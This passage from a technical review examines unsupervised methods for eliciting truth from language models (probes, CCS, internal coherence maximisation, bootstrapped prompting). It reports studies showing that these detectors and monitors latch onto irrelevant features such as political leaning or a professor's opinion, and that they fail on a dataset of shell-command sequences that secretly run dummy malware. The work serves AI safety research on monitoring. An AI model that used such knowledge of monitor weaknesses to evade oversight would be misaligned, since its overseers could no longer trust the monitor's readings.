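| Fictional | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Fictional, only if true in the story | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.46 |

Familiarity explains these results better than it explains the probes' results, though fiction was also very disruptive. The models' answers were unreliable even without any added text. They called only 61% of the true statements about cities true, and about 40% of those about medicine and words.

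The added text also turned some answers from "false" or "neither" into "true". In medicine, this happened to 30% of such answers with fiction but only 13% with invented statements. Fiction changed answers in both directions, while invented statements mainly moved them away from "true". A model could move away from "true" without losing confidence in the real fact. After 100 lines about places that don't exist, it may become more likely to choose "neither" whatever the next statement is, or it may treat that statement as part of the same imaginary world.

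### Familiarity as a condition for a probe to work

The two studies support the modest conclusion that probes are less reliable on text that a model predicts poorly, even after refitting, so a monitor should treat very high perplexity as a warning. The evidence that familiar subjects make probes more stable is much weaker, because noise affected the main probe about as much as invented names did. Separating the effects of wording and subject would require an experiment that presented known facts, fictional claims and invented names in both ordinary and unusual wording.

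Familiarity is also not enough. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete sentences about people and other subjects, then sorted the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's output changed. If it changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they classified the error as based on an association with the subject.

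A model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has often seen the two names together. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is more likely to be guessing. On Llama, error detectors had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 for errors made without a strong association, but only between 0.48 and 0.69 for errors based on a strong association. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject, rather than whether the answer is true.

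These were the model's own answers, so the activations may represent the errors as true, as with Azizian and colleagues' detectors. Errors based on an association made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular ones, so they are most common where the model has the most to recall.

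## Training without labels on realistic, mixed data

Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions that people cannot label. Real collections of such questions will probably be messy. Each question may come with an expert's opinion, nearly all may have the same answer, and some may have no answer. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets with each of these problems and tested CCS and competing methods on them. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base versions of Llama 3.1, which had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning.

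| Method | Training material |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None |
| Bootstrapped prompting | The model's own earlier answers |
| CCS, principal component analysis | Unlabelled contrast pairs from the task |
| Easy-to-hard probe | Labelled statements of the form "x is larger than y" |
| Supervised probe (the ceiling) | Labelled examples from the task |

In bootstrapped prompting, the model answers a batch of questions, and those answers go into the next prompt as solved examples. The model then answers another batch, and so on.

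Two choices that relied on labels helped the unsupervised probes. All the probes used the layer where CCS did best on labelled, ordinary mathematics questions. Canavan and colleagues also chose the sign of each unsupervised probe by its AUROC on labelled data, as Burns and colleagues had done with accuracy. The easy-to-hard probe gets its sign from the number comparisons instead. The good results for CCS therefore slightly overstate how well it would work without labels, and it had this help even where it did badly.

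### Competing features

The first dataset used school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each prompt contained a problem, one right and one wrong solution, and the claim that the first solution was more correct than the second. Canavan and colleagues then added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair.

| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor gives the same answer as one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
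| One solution has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation | Changes by less than 5 points |
| One solution is in the past or future tense | Changes by less than 2 points |

They suggest that agreement with the professor is the most salient of the three features, so the methods are more likely to find it than correctness. But, as in Ying and colleagues' sycophancy set, the professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer, and the model can't tell from a single prompt that this professor is right only half the time. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from reasonable deference. Replacing the professor's opinion with a die roll that selects one of the answers would show how much.

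Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues developed for such cases, made no appreciable difference here. This may be because the professor names a different number in each prompt, so the prompts do not form clear groups as the "Banana" and "Shed" reviews did.

The second dataset, LIAR, consists of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method gave answers that matched the leaning better than the correctness. All except the ensembles of principal components, described below, still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

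Probes can detect the combination of a statement's leaning and the answer word, as they did with "Banana". It is more surprising that most methods, including plain prompting, returned the other feature even though the prompt named the intended one.

Missing knowledge may explain part of this. A reader can usually tell a statement's political leaning from its wording, but checking a claim about a senator's voting record takes facts that a model with 8 billion parameters may not have. If so, the model contained little information about correctness for the methods to find. Even then, a user would still receive confident labels for political leaning presented as labels for truth.

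The third dataset, Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites, which people had rated for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The ensembles that had avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR failed on the comments, and bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, so a user could not have known in advance which of the two to trust.

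### When nearly every answer is the same

In the next experiment, Canavan and colleagues showed the model one mathematics solution at a time and varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. The test was always to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones.

CCS should fail if the training solutions are all right or all wrong. In either case, truth is constant within each group of texts, so normalisation should remove the truth signal along with the signal from the answer word.

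CCS and principal component analysis did much worse when trained only on correct solutions, as expected. When trained only on incorrect solutions, they did at least as well as on balanced data. The reason for expecting worse performance applies equally to both cases, and Canavan and colleagues call the difference surprising but don't explain it.

One possible explanation is that wrong solutions differ from one another more than correct ones do. Suppose that, on a scale of truth in the activations, a blatant mistake is at −1, a subtle mistake at −0.2 and a correct solution at 1. The mean of the two mistakes is −0.6, and subtracting it puts them at −0.4 and 0.4. A probe can learn this contrast, and a correct solution, at 1.6 after the same subtraction, lies further in the same direction. If correct solutions are all at 1, subtracting their mean leaves no contrast to learn. Training on solutions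 that all contain the same kind of mistake would test this explanation, because the advantage should disappear if it is right.

Good ranking would also not be enough in practice. A probe trained only on wrong solutions gives the average wrong solution a score of exactly 0, which is its threshold between true and false, so it would accept roughly half of the wrong solutions. The AUROC does not reflect this problem, and somebody without labels would not know how far to move the threshold.

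Detecting malicious computer commands is a more realistic case of uneven labels. Each example was a sequence of ten shell commands, most of them written by GPT-4o mini. The sequence either carried out an ordinary task or secretly downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe on the 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC above 0.75. It reached 0.87, although it had learned only from number comparisons. On the smaller model it reached 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS achieved there with balanced data.

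The unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced training sets. In a companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to salient features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences were of similar length, so a probe that measured length would separate them no better than chance. Recognising the style of a weaker model could inflate a probe's score, because that model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

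### Mathematics mixed with political norms

The last dataset tests methods on a mix of mathematics solutions and political claims, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. GPT-4o mini rewrote the political claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect solutions very low ones, and political claims scores in between.

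To measure this, Canavan and colleagues define relative confidence. Let G be the scores for mathematics and P the scores for political claims, with means μ_G and μ_P. If X is an equal mixture of the two,

relative confidence = ½ · Var(G) / Var(X), where

Var(X) = ½ · Var(G) + ½ · Var(P) + ¼ · (μ_G − μ_P)².

If the means are equal and the variances are 4 for mathematics and 1 for politics, the numerator is 2 and the denominator is 2 + 0.5, so the relative confidence is 80%. The last term penalises a method that pushes all the political claims to one side.

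| Scores | Var(G) | Var(P) | Gap between means | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political claims all in the middle | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Political claims less spread out | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Both equally spread out | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Political claims more spread out | 1 | 4 | 0 | 20% |
| The two subjects far apart | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5% |

The measure compares confidence on the two subjects but does not measure calibration on either, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the result unchanged. It would also be low for a method that was cautious about everything. Canavan and colleagues therefore report it alongside the AUROC for the mathematics questions.

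On the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a relative confidence below 60%. If the mean scores were equal, 60% would mean that the standard deviation of the mathematics scores was only 1.2 times that of the political scores. By this measure, the methods were nearly as confident about political norms as about arithmetic, and some were more confident about political norms.

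CCS failed differently from bootstrapped prompting. It mostly learned to separate mathematics from politics (last row of the table). The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues allows for this, since whether a question is about mathematics is a yes-or-no feature like any other.

Bootstrapped prompting ranked the mathematics solutions well, but it ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct. This may be due to its feedback loop, in which the model's answers become the solved examples in the next prompt. If the model at first accepts slightly more liberal claims than conservative ones, the examples suggest that liberal claims are correct, and the model accepts more of them in the next round.

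This may reveal a real leaning in the model, because a leaning that grows stronger with each round was presumably there at the start. But the size of the final scores comes from the repetition, so reading them as probabilities of truth would be misleading.

The supervised probe did much better. Canavan and colleagues trained it with correct solutions labelled 1, incorrect ones 0 and political claims 0.5, and it learned to place the political claims in the middle. This shows that a single direction can accommodate a third group when the training data include it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's comparison of two-way and three-way probes did not include such a test. The result doesn't show that the model represents political claims as undecided, because the probe could have learned to give middling scores to anything that looks like politics.

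Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset as a whole has the same weakness. Real datasets would rarely mix two such different kinds of text, and the difference made it easy for CCS to sort the examples by origin. A mix of political facts and political norms would be harder to sort this way and would better test whether a method can recognise that a question has no answer.

### Combining probes and adding easy labels

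Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train a single probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the unlabelled task and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. The CCS loss is meant to find features that matter in the task, and the supervised loss to exclude those unrelated to truth.

The other remedy is an ensemble, which adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes. These are either random directions or the leading principal components, in the hope that at least one of them tracks truth even if the most salient one does not. The team set the weights in two ways:

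- By consensus: each new probe joins with a weight of 1 if it agrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise. This prevents the probes from cancelling out.
- By easy labels: a probe's weight grows steeply with its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5.

Neither remedy worked reliably. The clearest gain was on LIAR, where ensembles of principal components tracked factual correctness more than political leaning. The same ensembles did not help with the news comments, and an ensemble that used easy labels ranked the mathematics solutions poorly when they were mixed with political data. Rescaling the probes so that no single one could dominate worsened the results on the prompts with the professor.

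A consensus among probes is useful only if they make different mistakes. When political leaning affects many directions in the activations, most probes may track it, and the vote will favour leaning over truth. Easy labels avoid this problem in principle, but number comparisons contain no politics, professors or insults. A probe that tracks the professor's opinion on school mathematics might still rank "nine is larger than four" correctly, so these labels would not exclude it.

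Canavan and colleagues did not test methods that finetune the model, or how models might deliberately interfere with the method they studied. They mention rebalancing as an untried remedy for uneven labels. A rough classifier would guess the labels, and the researcher would then sample equal numbers from each side. Their main worry is that people would not notice when a probe fails, because they would use these methods where they have no labels. On LIAR, for example, a user without labels would have had no sign that the probe was returning political leaning.

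### Internal coherence maximisation

The CCS loss scores each pair of answers separately, whereas a later method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), scores the labels of a whole dataset together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced ICM, which outscored CCS on three benchmarks in that paper. ICM uses the model's predicted words instead of its activations, so it is not a probe, but it has the same aim as CCS and also relies on consistency.

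The method looks for labels that the model can predict from one another. For each question x with label y, it puts all the other labelled questions into the prompt and records the probability that the model gives to y. The score of a set of labels is

score = α · Σ log P(y | x, all the other labelled questions) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually between 20 and 50. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, such as calling two different answers to the same sum true. Suppose there are three questions. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9, the sum of the logarithms is −0.32. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, it is −2.12, so the first set of labels is better.

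The rule against contradictions exists because a set in which every label is "true" is also very predictable. With α at 50, however, one contradiction carries only a small penalty, and the search left many in place until the team added a step that repairs them directly.

Trying every set of labels is impossible, so the search proceeds as follows:

- Give eight questions random labels.
- Pick another question and give it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the others.
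- Repair any contradictions, changing older labels if necessary.
- Keep the change if the score improves. Otherwise keep it with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in the score and T falls over time.

The temperature T starts at 10, so the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 61% of the time. After 2,500 steps, it accepts such a change about 1% of the time. This lets the search escape from a bad start early on and settle later. The team then finetunes the model on the labels the search has found.

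| Task | ICM | Training on labels from outside |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| More helpful and harmless reply (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's labels) |
| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |

Five human annotators were right only about 60% of the time on the last task, so ICM brought out an ability that human labels could not have taught. The team also used a version of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched an assistant trained on Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

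The paper includes a task on which ICM was bound to fail. The team imagined a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about this preference. ICM did no better than chance. Labels that followed the reader's taste would probably have scored highly, since a model can learn such a rule from examples. But nothing steers the search towards those labels, because it builds on the model's own idea of a better poem.

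### Does it escape the objections to CCS?

The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to Farquhar and colleagues, who argued that many features besides truth satisfy the logical rules. Three ways of labelling the political statements in LIAR show that this answer is only partial.

| Labels | Lowest possible CCS loss | Predictable from one another |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 0 | No |
| "True" if the statement is left-wing | 0 | Yes |
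| "True" if the statement is correct | 0 | Where the model knows the facts |

ICM rules out the first row, which the CCS loss could not do, but it does not rule out the second, because political leaning is a coherent concept that a language model can easily infer from a few examples, and it may well be more predictable than correctness. A character's opinions would raise the same problem if they followed a pattern.

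Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting on their datasets instead of ICM, because Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that it needed much less compute and was about as accurate. The substitution is reasonable but leaves some room for doubt, since bootstrapping does not directly optimise mutual predictability and, in their version, enforces no logical rules.

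Shrivastava and colleagues also examined where ICM's good results come from. On the three main benchmarks, a prompt with a few randomly labelled examples recovered 53% to 93% of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and the accuracy with many correct examples, so much of the gain comes from showing the model what the task looks like. Bootstrapping combined with logical consistency recovered 83% to 100%. When they ran the original code on the Alpaca task, the labels' accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without correct labels to check against would not know when to stop.

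The TruthfulQA result has a more serious problem because its consistency rule uses the correct labels. Answers with the same correct label must receive the same label from the search. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all marked wrong. The rule forces the search to accept all four or reject all four. A model that can identify London as a capital can therefore label Saint Petersburg correctly even when its prediction for that answer is uncertain. ICM's 90.9% is not a fully unsupervised result, and its lead over CCS on this benchmark is partly due to this leak of the correct labels.

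The two methods may also be more similar than they look. Shrivastava and colleagues built a probe on the same principle, which looks for labels that a probe trained on the other examples can predict, and it performed about as well as CCS. They think both methods favour labels that divide the activations with a wide margin, and that CCS does this through its confidence term. A salient feature gives a wide margin whether or not it concerns truth.

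Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical account of ICM and related methods in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the joint probability the model assigns to them when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM maximises a close variant in which the model predicts each answer from all the others. They prove that, among methods that penalise complicated sets of answers, the one with the best worst-case guarantee uses the prior that most closely matches the process that produced the correct labels. They argue that, in practice, this prior is a pretrained language model.

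Accuracy in this theorem means agreement with the process that produced the labels. A pretrained model approximates the process that produces human writing, so coherence should recover the correct answers to questions that people generally get right. Where people share a consistent misconception, the most coherent answers may repeat it. Shrivastava and colleagues give this as a reason not to expect their simple methods to extract superhuman knowledge from very powerful models.

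ICM can closely follow human opinion on moral questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied it to claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice". On four models, its labels agreed with those of crowdworkers at least 81% of the time. On everyday moral judgements, it raised Mistral-7B's agreement from 67% to 96%. Alizadeh and colleagues regard this as evidence of latent moral reasoning, and it is a good result for someone who wants a model to share common values. It is less reassuring as a test of truth, because ICM labels moral norms "true" or "false" in the same way as it labels arithmetic.

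ICM still divides the questions when there is no consensus to recover. In an online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter who had reimplemented ICM reported running it on everyday moral dilemmas and regularly asking the model to explain its labels. The explanations came to centre on a contrast between restraint and self-care on one side and assertiveness and duty on the other. The commenter compared this to principal component analysis, which also picks out whatever varies most.

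ICM in this form has no label for questions without an answer. Canavan and colleagues gave the model one in their best-case prompts, where the solved examples labelled political claims "indeterminate". A search could allow the same label, but it would need a new rule to prevent it from labelling everything "indeterminate", because such a dataset would be perfectly predictable and contain no contradictions.
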